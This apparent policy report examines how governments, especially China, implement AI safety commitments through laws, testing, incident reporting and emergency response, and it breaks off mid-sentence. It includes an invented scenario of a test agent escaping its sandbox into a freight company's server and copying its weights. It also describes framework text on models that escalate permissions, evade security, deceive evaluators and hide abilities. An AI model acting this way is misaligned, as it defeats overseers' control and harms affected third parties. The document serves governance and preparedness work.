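# How states carry out AI safety commitments: legal rules, monitoring, early warning and emergency response

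## What a national AI safety commitment consists of

A national AI safety commitment is a public promise by a state about how it will prevent, detect or respond to harm from artificial intelligence (AI). China, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and individual American states have made such promises. Most concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Officials worry that these models could help people build biological or chemical weapons or attack computer networks, and that a model might one day act in ways nobody can stop. The promises vary widely in how much they oblige anyone to do, and much of that variation comes from the form they take.

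### Speeches, plans, pledges, standards and statutes

A leader's speech is the loosest form of commitment. Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response set a direction for Chinese officials but bound no company. A government plan is firmer because it makes the subject part of a ministry's work. China's emergency response plan of February 2025, for example, lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Technical standards are more exact. China's standard for generative AI services covers 31 categories of risk and gives developers concrete criteria for testing a model before release, though it is recommended rather than compulsory. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes the speech, the plan and the standard.

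Governments also collect pledges from companies. In 2024 sixteen AI companies promised to define the point at which a model's risks become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) reprints the text. A law can require much the same thing. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a written plan that ties specified safeguards to specified dangerous capabilities. Voluntary commitments can also be linked to binding law. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the binding AI Act, while other companies have to show compliance some other way.

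When a government gets sixteen companies to sign a safety commitment, the companies have promised to test their models and hold them back if necessary, but the government itself may have promised nothing. Under a statute, the state also undertakes to check and enforce, but even a statute can leave the state's own part vague. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that a developer's thresholds trigger only the developer's measures, and that existing instruments do not specify the state's share of the work: verifying, compelling, receiving reports and acting on them. Companies can also revise their promises, as the AI developer Anthropic did in February 2026, when it changed its safety framework so that any slowdown by the company now depends on verifiable measures by its rivals. A state that relies on such frameworks has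 to notice when they change. Outsiders judging the state will look for costly signals, which are acts that an insincere government would be unwilling to perform.

### The four working parts

To work in practice, a commitment needs rules, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Rules set out who has which duties. Technical monitoring means testing AI models and watching their use to learn what they can do and what they are doing. Early warning means reporting signs of danger to someone who can act before serious harm occurs. Emergency response means containing an incident, limiting its harm and restoring what it damaged.

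Legislators often use a compute threshold to decide which AI models a law covers. Legal duties apply when the computation used to train a model exceeds a set amount, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps). The threshold is convenient because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, but training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, therefore defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed amount of compute, on the ground that the frontier also shifts with the tools and permissions a model receives. These matter most for agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little human supervision, because regulators face a different system once the same model can run programs and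 log in to other machines.

The rules must also define what counts as an incident. Broadly, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, and a near miss is an event that could readily have become an incident but did not. Each law narrows the definition of an incident in its own way, and whether near misses count is disputed. International aviation rules have long required investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) finds that under the EU's AI Act and SB 53, the duty to report in most cases begins only after harm has occurred.

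### An invented event

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased agent on a Friday night. The agent's task is to break into a practice network the developer built. Because somebody misconfigured a gateway, the agent finds a route to the internet and logs in to a freight company's server. It reads a few files without breaking anything.

Rules set months before the event determine whether this developer has any duties, whether its safety framework names a person who can halt a test, and whether it must tell anyone outside the company what happened. If the rules define an incident as requiring harm, the developer could plausibly treat the event as a near miss and keep it to itself. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would instead require a developer to write a "national security case" before release, a structured argument that the model poses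 no unacceptable threat, and to report any event that weakens a claim in it. A claim that the agent cannot leave its test environment would fail as soon as the agent left, whether or not any files were involved. However, the scheme, which is not law anywhere, covers only models already in public use, so it would not apply to the invented agent. Ortega mentions only in passing that it could extend to a developer's internal models.

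The developer and the freight company are the two parties that could notice. The developer has the agent's logs and knows what the agent is. The freight company's security staff may see a strange login, but they cannot tell that an AI system was behind it. The state sees nothing unless its own testers happen to be working with the developer that night. This is close to how detection works in general. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, observes that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking.

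The engineer on duty must then tell someone with authority over the test, and the company must tell a government agency, within 24 hours of discovery under Ortega's proposal. Somebody must also tell the freight company, which still has an intruder's session open on its server. The agency then has to decide how serious the incident is. Gomez and colleagues propose a rule for sorting incidents for international purposes, with three outcomes: escalate, alert or discard. A loss of control by the developer leads to escalation at once, whether or not harm has followed. A near miss that exposes a weakness in other systems or countries leads to an alert, so that others can check their own. The Friday event would probably lead to an alert if the engineer ended the test within minutes, but it would lead to escalation if the engineer tried to end it and could not.

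To stop the agent, the developer can end its own test and the freight company can unplug its own server, and neither needs permission. Stopping it is harder if the agent has copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to machines rented from a cloud provider. The developer can't shut down that copy. The cloud provider can, but it will want a contract clause or a legal order before it cuts off a paying customer, and in most places it is unclear which official could sign such an order at night or on a weekend. Mengesha and colleagues use a very similar scenario to test governments' readiness: who would detect the incident, which agency would be responsible for it, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers could stop it.

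To repair the damage, the freight company changes its passwords and restores its server, the developer fixes the gateway, and the cloud provider deletes the copy. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containment, which stops the event, from neutralisation, which removes its cause, and warns that lifting containment before neutralisation is complete allows the event to start again. Other developers still have the same misconfigured gateway. They do not have to fix it unless an agency can order them to, and Ortega would give the agency that power.

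A loss of control, as the term is used here, is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. The invented event therefore becomes a loss of control only when the off switch fails. Other definitions are stricter or looser. Gruetzemacher adopts that of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". A single stray copy on rented machines would hardly meet that standard. Apollo Research, a group that studies AI safety, found existing definitions so varied that it proposed a scale running from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. The choice of definition affects planning, because an emergency plan that starts only at the strict end leaves everything milder to the developer. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control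 incident should trigger an emergency response.

### The emergency cycle and the if-then commitment

Emergency managers use much the same cycle for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks: prepare, detect and warn, respond, recover and review. The review of one event informs preparation for the next. China's Emergency Response Law divides the work this way, and NIST, the US standards institute, uses a similar cycle for computer security. The four working parts of an AI safety commitment fit the cycle fairly well. Rules belong to preparation, technical monitoring and early warning to detection, and emergency response to response, recovery and review. Preparation also includes rehearsal. For example, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on an exercise that ran the same AI crisis four times before a simulated committee of the US National Security Council.

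The if-then commitment is the most developed tool for the early stages of the cycle. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and development or deployment waits until they are. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 *Science* paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers, recommends commitments of this kind. The Carnegie Endowment's primer works through an example in detail. The "if" is a tripwire capability, in this case the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has no expertise, but has perhaps a college education, $50,000 and six months. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice,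 and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights.

Testers cannot run the decisive experiment because it would involve making the weapon. They instead use easier tasks, such as questions about laboratory work, and reason that a model that fails these would also fail the harder task. But a model that passes may still lack the dangerous capability, so the developer needs a buffer, with safeguards that apply when tests suggest the tripwire is near and not only when it has demonstrably been crossed.

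The device lets people who disagree about when a danger will arrive agree on what to do if it does. But it has weaknesses. A model may perform better after testing than during it, when someone prompts it differently or gives it more tools. Harms that build up from many small events have no single point that would trigger a response. The parties may also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Mengesha and colleagues note that disagreement over thresholds has blocked joint action in climate negotiations, and that developers' published thresholds differ substantially, with no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

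States can make if-then commitments of their own. For example, a state might commit that if government testers find that a model can break into well-defended networks unaided, a named agency will warn power grid operators within a day and may suspend the model's release. The state must carry out this response itself, so it has to decide in advance who will act, and with what authority and staff. Zhang and colleagues map developers' safety frameworks onto the first two phases of the Chinese cycle, prevention and monitoring. They openly prioritize preventing emergencies over responding to them. That priority is reasonable, but even good safety frameworks then leave the later phases largely to other instruments.

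### Reporting and responding

Most of the new legal duties concern reporting by companies to officials. A report does not itself contain an incident, and it is of little use if the official who receives it has no staff to send and no power to issue orders. In Ortega's proposal, the company first notifies the agency, which then coordinates containment where appropriate, investigates the cause and requires fixes. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) lists what a crisis response needs beyond information, including protocols for shutting models down, ways to distribute software fixes quickly, and back-channels between governments.

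Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how much of this a competent government could improvise. They drew up 65 response capabilities and rated 13 of them against 28 crisis scenarios. All but one of the 13 generally needed preparation, and some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 at once, so a state with most of them might still fail. The team calls the results illustrative, since it did the rating itself, with at most two ratings for each capability. Still, the need for preparation is hard to dispute, because several of the capabilities depend on legal powers that officials cannot create at short notice. Incident reporting is also still patchy. The World Internet Conference's review of public information on 24 countries found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

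AI also strains ordinary emergency planning, first because some events may unfold faster than people can decide what to do. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends circuit breakers for accidental losses of control. These are automatic cut-offs, like the trading halts of stock exchanges or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Where an AI system is actively working against its operators, Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate escalation, from isolating particular machines up to cutting networks or even power, with human authorisation because these measures do great damage. The scheme is sensible but leaves out detection, which is needed to trigger a circuit breaker.

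A private firm usually holds that signal. The state owns many of the gauges used to monitor floods, but the logs, test results and model involved in an AI incident belong to the developer, while the damage may appear on someone else's machines. Waiting for proof of harm makes sense only if the party with the duty to report can see the harm. Gomez and colleagues therefore make this separation between evidence and damage one of their conditions for requiring a report before harm is confirmed, along with a narrow window for intervention and a high probability of severe, irreversible harm.

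Past frequencies also give planners little help. Governments commonly rank hazards by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. This works tolerably when there are decades of records, but the records for AI are few and poor. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, as Business Standard (2026) reported, Elham Tabassi, formerly chief AI adviser at NIST, said that most of the incidents worth worrying about "cannot be reliably predicted before deployment". Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's digital champion at the European Commission, complained that existing monitoring does not explain why incidents happen, and without knowing the causes, planners can infer little about a new kind of model from a count of past events. Even a correct ranking can mislead. Influenza headed the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations did not allow for the symptomless spread of COVID-19.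 Mengesha and colleagues conclude that governments should stop trying to pick the most likely AI crisis and ask which capabilities would be useful in many different ones. In their pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried.

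## China's laws and emergency plan for AI incidents

China manages AI incidents through an emergency system that it built for earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents. Xi Jinping has called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, and Chinese agencies have produced at least one document on each. Several of these documents are binding on companies, but the one that deals most directly with AI emergencies is a non-binding guide from a standards committee.

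### From the Politburo to the World AI Conference

In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, linked AI safety with national security. On 28 February 2025 the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, held a study session on public safety. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the session grouped AI with disaster prevention, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity as areas where the state should act before harm occurs.

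Xi called for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response at another Politburo study session in April 2025. Some of this work had already begun, so he was endorsing existing work at least as much as ordering new work. Zhang and colleagues recount that in September 2024 Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, joined an international group of experts in asking governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. In December 2024 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released a draft guide to emergencies in generative AI services.

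Xi returned to the subject on 17 July 2026, before foreign leaders at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. His speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), listed laws and regulations first, followed by "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". The stated aim was now to keep AI "always under human control". Near the end, he also urged his audience to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The official summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), repeats the passage on monitoring almost word for word but omits the line on loss of control.

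The speech commits China to less than it first appears. The "we" who should put these systems in place seems to mean all countries. Xi said that China is continuously improving its own laws, policies and ethical principles, but he gave no date or responsible agency for the safety measures. He attached numbers to other promises, including 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also announced that a new World AI Cooperation Organization had come into being. The speech does not explain how China would handle an AI incident at home, so one has to look at its domestic laws and plans.

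| Instrument | Part of the pledge | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law | Early warning, emergency response | Binding statute |
| National Emergency Response Plan, 2025 | Monitoring, emergency response | Directs government bodies |
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Laws, checks before release | Binding regulation |
| Cybersecurity Law, amended 2025 | Laws, monitoring | Binding statute |
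| Cybersecurity incident reporting measures, 2025 | Early warning | Binding regulation |
| Standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Testing and monitoring | Recommended, but supports registration |
| TC260 emergency response guide, 2025 | Early warning, emergency response | Advisory |

The table includes no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put such a law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. In March 2025, however, the Standing Committee of the national legislature promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI, and Concordia AI judged that a law appeared distant. In a paper published in June 2026, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the legislature had still not passed a law intended to regulate AI.

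### The emergency plan and the Emergency Response Law

The Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council released the National Emergency Response Plan on 25 February 2025, replacing a version from 2005. The plan sets out how China prevents, responds to and recovers from major disasters. Its section on risks that need monitoring lists AI security alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases, animal epidemics and financial anomalies.

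Because the plan lists AI, emergency officials can cite it when they ask for staff or information to deal with AI risks, which they could not do under the 2005 version. Zhang and colleagues infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, meaning destruction on the scale of a major natural disaster. The other risks listed with AI do suggest this, but they include financial anomalies, so the listing does not prove that officials expect mass casualties. The listing also does not define an AI emergency, set the point at which the state takes over from a company, or require developers to share their test results. Concordia AI observed at the time that more detailed measures for frontier AI "remain to be seen".

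The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT)'s trial emergency plan for data security incidents, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, shows what such measures look like in a neighbouring field. It defines an incident as tampering with, destroying, leaking or illegally obtaining or using data in a way that harms national security, the public interest or someone's lawful rights. It sorts incidents into four grades, from "especially major" down to "general", and puts a named leadership group in the ministry in charge. A line in a list of risks does not give AI incidents a definition, grades or a leadership group.

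The ministry's plan cites the Emergency Response Law as part of its legal basis. That law follows the usual cycle of preparation, early warning, response and recovery, which China has used for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health emergencies. This system gives officials shared terms and a settled division of labour, which a new AI agency would have to develop from scratch.

The scheme fits AI less well in the second phase. For earthquakes, a state agency, the China Earthquake Administration, monitors seismic activity and issues warnings. Zhang and colleagues argue that AI developers must monitor their models' capabilities in the same way. The comparison is helpful, but it makes companies do the monitoring instead of the state, and a company may lose money by raising the alarm. Whether early warning works therefore depends on what the law requires companies to check and report.

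### What companies must do

The strongest duties apply before a service opens to the public. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which cover public-facing services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Article 17 requires providers of these services to register their models and pass a security assessment. Article 4 requires them to uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, deal fairly in commerce, respect individual rights and be adequately transparent and reliable.

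The CAC enforces the assessment duty. In September 2025 it publicised the case of a Zhejiang company whose app let users swap faces in photographs and videos. The company had neither carried out the required security assessment nor clearly labelled the synthetic images. The CAC ordered app stores to remove the app, citing the Interim Measures among other rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest, *人工智能月刊* (2025). Removal from app stores could also help to contain an incident, although here the CAC used it to enforce compliance.

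An October 2025 amendment to the 2016 Cybersecurity Law added language on AI risk monitoring, risk assessment and security oversight. This gives one of Xi's words a basis in statute. Zhang and colleagues mention no specific test or deadline for developers in the amendment, so lower-level rules have to supply the working detail.

One such set of rules is the CAC's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which were released on 11 September 2025 and took effect on 1 November (CMS, *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents*, 2025). They apply to every network operator in China (Bird & Bird, *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China*, 2025). The deadline for reporting certain incidents is four hours (DLA Piper, 2025), much shorter than the 24 hours after discovery that Ortega proposed for AI incidents.

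Whether an AI incident falls under these measures depends on what it damages. DLA Piper summarises the definition as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, and negatively affects the nation, society or the economy. The cause may be an attack, human factors or a software defect. An AI agent that corrupts a hospital's database would therefore seem to count, whether a criminal misused the agent or it malfunctioned. A chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen would seem not to count, because it harms no network.

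The harm requirement also excludes near misses. In the invented case of the agent that escapes its practice network and logs in to a freight company's server, both the developer and the freight company operate networks, so either might have to report the incident if reading a few files counts as harm to data. If it does not, the authorities may not hear of the incident, and other developers with the same misconfigured gateway will not learn of the problem.

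### A recommended standard with practical weight

GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard for generative AI services, took effect on the same day as the reporting measures. The standard is only recommended, but according to its introduction it supports registration, testing and evaluation, so a company that wants its service registered has a strong reason to meet it. Companies that provide such services, including DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business, helped draft it, as did the national computer emergency team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

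The requirements are unusually concrete. According to CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), providers must reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must also regularly inspect models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. For the central test, testers sample the model's unfiltered answers, at least 90 percent of which must be free of all 31 types of risk. The model must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, which discourages developers from passing the test by making the model refuse everything.

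A 90 percent pass rate makes sense for insults, bias or factual errors, where a single lapse usually does limited harm and filters can catch some of the rest. It would not suit weapons advice, where one usable answer could be enough to cause serious harm. Zhang and colleagues describe the 31 types as covering content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. The standard also asks providers to plan for security emergencies, but a company could score well on all 31 types without anyone checking whether its model can copy itself to another machine.

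Enforcement is uncertain too. The translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubt that the stricter measures are enforceable, given the "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" among Chinese AI companies. The face-swap case shows that the CAC will act against a provider that skips its assessment, but not how closely officials examine completed assessments.

### The TC260 emergency response guide

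TC260 finished its emergency guide on 15 September 2025 and published it a week later. It is the closest thing China has to an operating manual for AI incidents, and is written for both providers of generative AI services and the government departments that respond to incidents. TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a later draft in the same series on the safe use of AI, describes the series in its foreword as technical documents that spread knowledge of standards and offer practical guidance. Ignoring the emergency guide is not in itself illegal, but TC260 wrote it to help carry out the Interim Measures, which are binding.

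The guide sorts incidents into ten categories. TC260 took the scheme from a national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents, GB/T 20986-2023, and applied it to the causes, attack methods and harms of generative AI. LexisNexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) names three of the categories: information content incidents, data security incidents and cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues list cyberattacks generated by AI, tampering with models and backdoors among the events the guide covers.

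Incidents are graded at four levels of severity. *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), a report from the regulatory news service MLex, says the level depends on the importance of the affected service and data, the seriousness of the business losses and the degree of social harm. The level determines how quickly a provider reports the incident. *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, says incidents at "Level 3 and above" call for immediate reporting and lower ones for routine reporting. Chinese emergency plans usually make Level 1 the most severe. If the guidelines do the same, immediate reporting covers every level except the lowest.

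The tasks follow the Emergency Response Law, except that the guide puts recovery inside the response phase and uses the last phase for review. It sensibly makes this change because restoring a chatbot takes hours or days, while rebuilding a town after an earthquake takes years.

In the preparedness phase, a provider writes a response strategy and separate measures for each category and level of incident. It sets up and trains a response team and runs drills. It also builds a knowledge base of security risks, maintains keyword libraries, protects its data and arranges outside help. For monitoring and early warning, the provider decides what to watch, analyses the data and sets up automatic alerts. TC260 recommends watching the model's inputs and outputs in real time.

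Once an alert proves serious, staff assess and grade the incident, activate the matching plan, investigate, deal with the cause, restore the service and test it before normal use resumes. Afterwards they evaluate their performance, rehearse again and record what they learned. The guide is easy to adopt because a bank's security team would recognise almost all of these steps, but it offers less help with a model that resists being switched off.

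China is also working on international guidance. In August 2026 MIIT, the phone maker Vivo, another Chinese company and a South Korean university submitted a revised draft on managing security incidents in generative AI services to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The draft covers the same subject as TC260's guide, but that is not enough to treat it as TC260's submission. ITU's entry for the draft, *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026), lists neither TC260 nor its guide among the sources.

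### Grading a hospital incident

Suppose an intruder tampers with the model behind a booking assistant that several city hospitals use. For six hours, the assistant tells patients that open clinics are closed and reveals appointment records to anyone who types a certain phrase. The event fits two of the guide's categories because the tampering is a cyberattack and the leak is a data security incident.

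The affected service and data are important because hospitals depend on the service and the records are medical. The business losses are modest, perhaps a day offline and some compensation. The social harm is local if patients miss appointments, but much greater if someone misses urgent treatment. A provisional grade of Level 3, one step above the lowest, and an immediate report seem reasonable. The final level would depend on the guide's cut-offs, and a death or a leak affecting millions of people would lead to a more severe grade.

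If an engineer instead found the backdoor in a routine inspection, before anyone had used it, nobody would have lost money or missed an appointment. The event would rank at the lowest level on the criteria of loss and social harm, if it counted as an incident at all, even though other hospitals' systems might have the same backdoor.

This difficulty is worse for dangerous capabilities. A provider's tests might show that a new model can help plan a biological attack. Criteria based mainly on consequences will tend to rank this finding low because it involves no damaged service or measurable loss, even though it is the kind of finding an early warning system most needs.

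### OpenClaw

In early 2026 Chinese authorities had to respond to the risks of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that was spreading quickly through technology companies and local governments. In February an MIIT vulnerability database carried a warning that the agent's "blurred trust boundaries" and its ability to act continuously and call on outside resources could lead to unauthorised operations. In March the national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete emails or core production data. Central regulators also moved to restrict its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed trade body, urged organisations to monitor the agent in real time and shut it down if it behaved abnormally.

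Zhang and colleagues, who describe the episode, treat it as a limited but real case of AI acting against a user's intent. It is fair evidence that Chinese agencies can issue a warning quickly and that the state can limit use in the organisations it controls. The authorities used security notices and administrative restrictions, which are ordinary tools that don't require an emergency declaration. Detection was also easy because anyone could download and examine OpenClaw. Officials don't have comparable access to unreleased models inside companies.

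### The objection that the rules target content

Critics argue that China's AI rules are mainly about controlling what people read. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a note on a 2024 draft of the national standard, describes the draft's main purpose as preventing content "the Communist Party finds objectionable", including pornography, hate speech, copyright infringement and criticism of the party's monopoly on power. *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), by the consultancy Trivium China, also treats the emergency guide as content control, while acknowledging that the guide addresses cyberattacks too. The guide's keyword libraries also suggest a focus on content, since keywords work well for finding forbidden phrases but poorly for detecting that an agent has begun to copy itself.

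Zhang and colleagues largely accept the criticism. They write that current measures primarily target content and security harms rather than catastrophic risks, and that catastrophic risk has entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents. One of these is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. A TC260 draft from February 2024 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks and mentioned models that replicate themselves, write malware or help to make biological or chemical weapons. The 31 risk types in the later standard, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, are much closer to everyday harms.

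The objection is a good description of what Chinese companies must do today, but a weaker prediction of what they will have to do later. The regulator already requires registration and tests before release, so it could add tests about biological weapons to those about slander without a new agency or licensing system.

### Making safety frameworks a condition of registration

Before offering a model to the public, a provider is already required under the national standard to keep documents on its training data, data labelling and plan for monitoring the service, and the model must pass the content tests. Zhang and colleagues propose adding a safety framework to the documents and tests for catastrophic risk to the assessment. The framework would have to identify several dangerous capabilities beyond those of the current model, and state what extra safeguards the company will apply when a later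 model reaches each one.

Regulators could let companies set these thresholds themselves, as California does, or set the thresholds and prescribe the safeguards for them. They could also require companies to run an existing test suite from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and report the results. The legislature could also write the duty into a future AI law, which would take longer but give it a firmer basis than a recommended standard.

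Zhang and colleagues have good reason to distrust a purely voluntary approach. Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, promised at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and none of them had done so by the time of the paper. Several Western signatories had also failed to publish. A registration requirement would at least give officials a document to examine and a reason to refuse approval if a company didn't submit one.

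It would not guarantee that the document is good. The tests can find only the dangers their designers thought of, and a company that assesses itself may leave out bad results. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems, along with the risk that government tests become rigid. They suggest further measures for the response phase, which frameworks largely leave unspecified. These include cutting off public and internal access to a dangerous model and having computing providers suspend the hardware a runaway model needs.

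The timing of registration leaves another gap. The Interim Measures and the national standard cover services offered to the public, but some of the most serious risks may arise when a company tests a new agent on its own machines. A company that has already registered a model would have a framework whose thresholds could apply to its next model during training. A new company, or one that builds models only for its own use, could run a highly capable agent for months without filing anything.

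## How China tests and watches advanced models

Chinese law leaves most monitoring to the companies that build AI models. Several public institutions also test models, but only the internet regulator, the CAC, has clear legal power to make a company cooperate. The others mostly study models that anyone can obtain, so they tend to learn of a dangerous ability after release.

### Who can demand access to a model

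| Body | What it is | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Internet regulator | Can require providers of public services to cooperate |
| CNCERT | National computer emergency team | Public software; no evident power to demand more |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Research academy under the industry ministry, MIIT | Public models and any that developers submit |
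| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research institute | Public models and any that developers submit |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | Research institute headed by Zeng Yi | No evident power to demand models |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Network of existing institutions | Does no testing of its own |

The CAC decides on registration and can inspect a service after it opens. Article 19 of the Interim Measures on generative AI requires providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and supply technical support and data. This duty, like registration, applies only to services open to the public. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* points out that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Anthropic has called for such monitors.

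CNCERT and MIIT's vulnerability database publish warnings about security flaws, as they did with OpenClaw. The database also covers foreign products, and in July 2026 it carried a warning about a backdoor in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global* reports that Anthropic had acknowledged adding tracking code to catch people copying its models.

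Research institutes can learn a lot about Chinese models without legal powers because developers increasingly publish the models' weights. A tester can download such an "open-weight" model and examine it without a commercial service's filters. But by the time testers can download the model, so can everyone else, and the developer cannot recall it.

CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It began work in February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) drew on dozens of interviews and concluded that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models, but some of its members do, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.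 They test for risks ranging from content that the government thinks harmful to China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

In 2025, CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later AI Frontiers article by the same three researchers. Many observers had expected more, because the party's Third Plenum had called for an "AI safety supervision system" the year before. CnAISDA's founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic risks. The network's loose structure is politically useful because the government does not have to choose between rival institutions, but it also means that no single institution is clearly responsible for following up a worrying test.

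China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, seems to want firmer oversight. In an article summarised in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, he called for a supervision platform for AI safety and stronger monitoring and early warning. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI is transforming cyberattacks. China's registration system is of little use here, because it gives officials no access to a model that an American company does not offer in China.

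### Loss of control in TC260's framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260 has published its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework shows which dangers the committee takes seriously, and its views on loss of control have changed quickly.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) listed loss of control last among its risks, under ethics. It warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. It offered few remedies. It said that systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas should have efficient emergency controls. It also proposed registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" had reached a certain threshold, which it did not specify. This would have covered a powerful model whether or not the public could use it, whereas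 the registration duty in force depends on the service.

Version 2.0 of the framework followed on 15 September 2025 and made preventing loss of control a governing principle, alongside trustworthy use. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) called it a significant upgrade. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) described it as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The two concerns are connected because someone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy.

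TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. The CAC guided the work, and its data and technology centre helped with the drafting, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website, 新华网. The framework's principle on loss of control now closely follows the measures listed in Xi's speech in Shanghai two months earlier.

In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 writes that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It adds that whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what humans can foresee and control "demands attention and vigilance". The quoted words are the official English, as given in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American advocacy group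 MIRI.

More important for testers is a new entry on models that depart from expected behaviour. To finish a task, a model may break rules, give itself system permissions, take outside resources or get around security measures. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box in the text gives examples:

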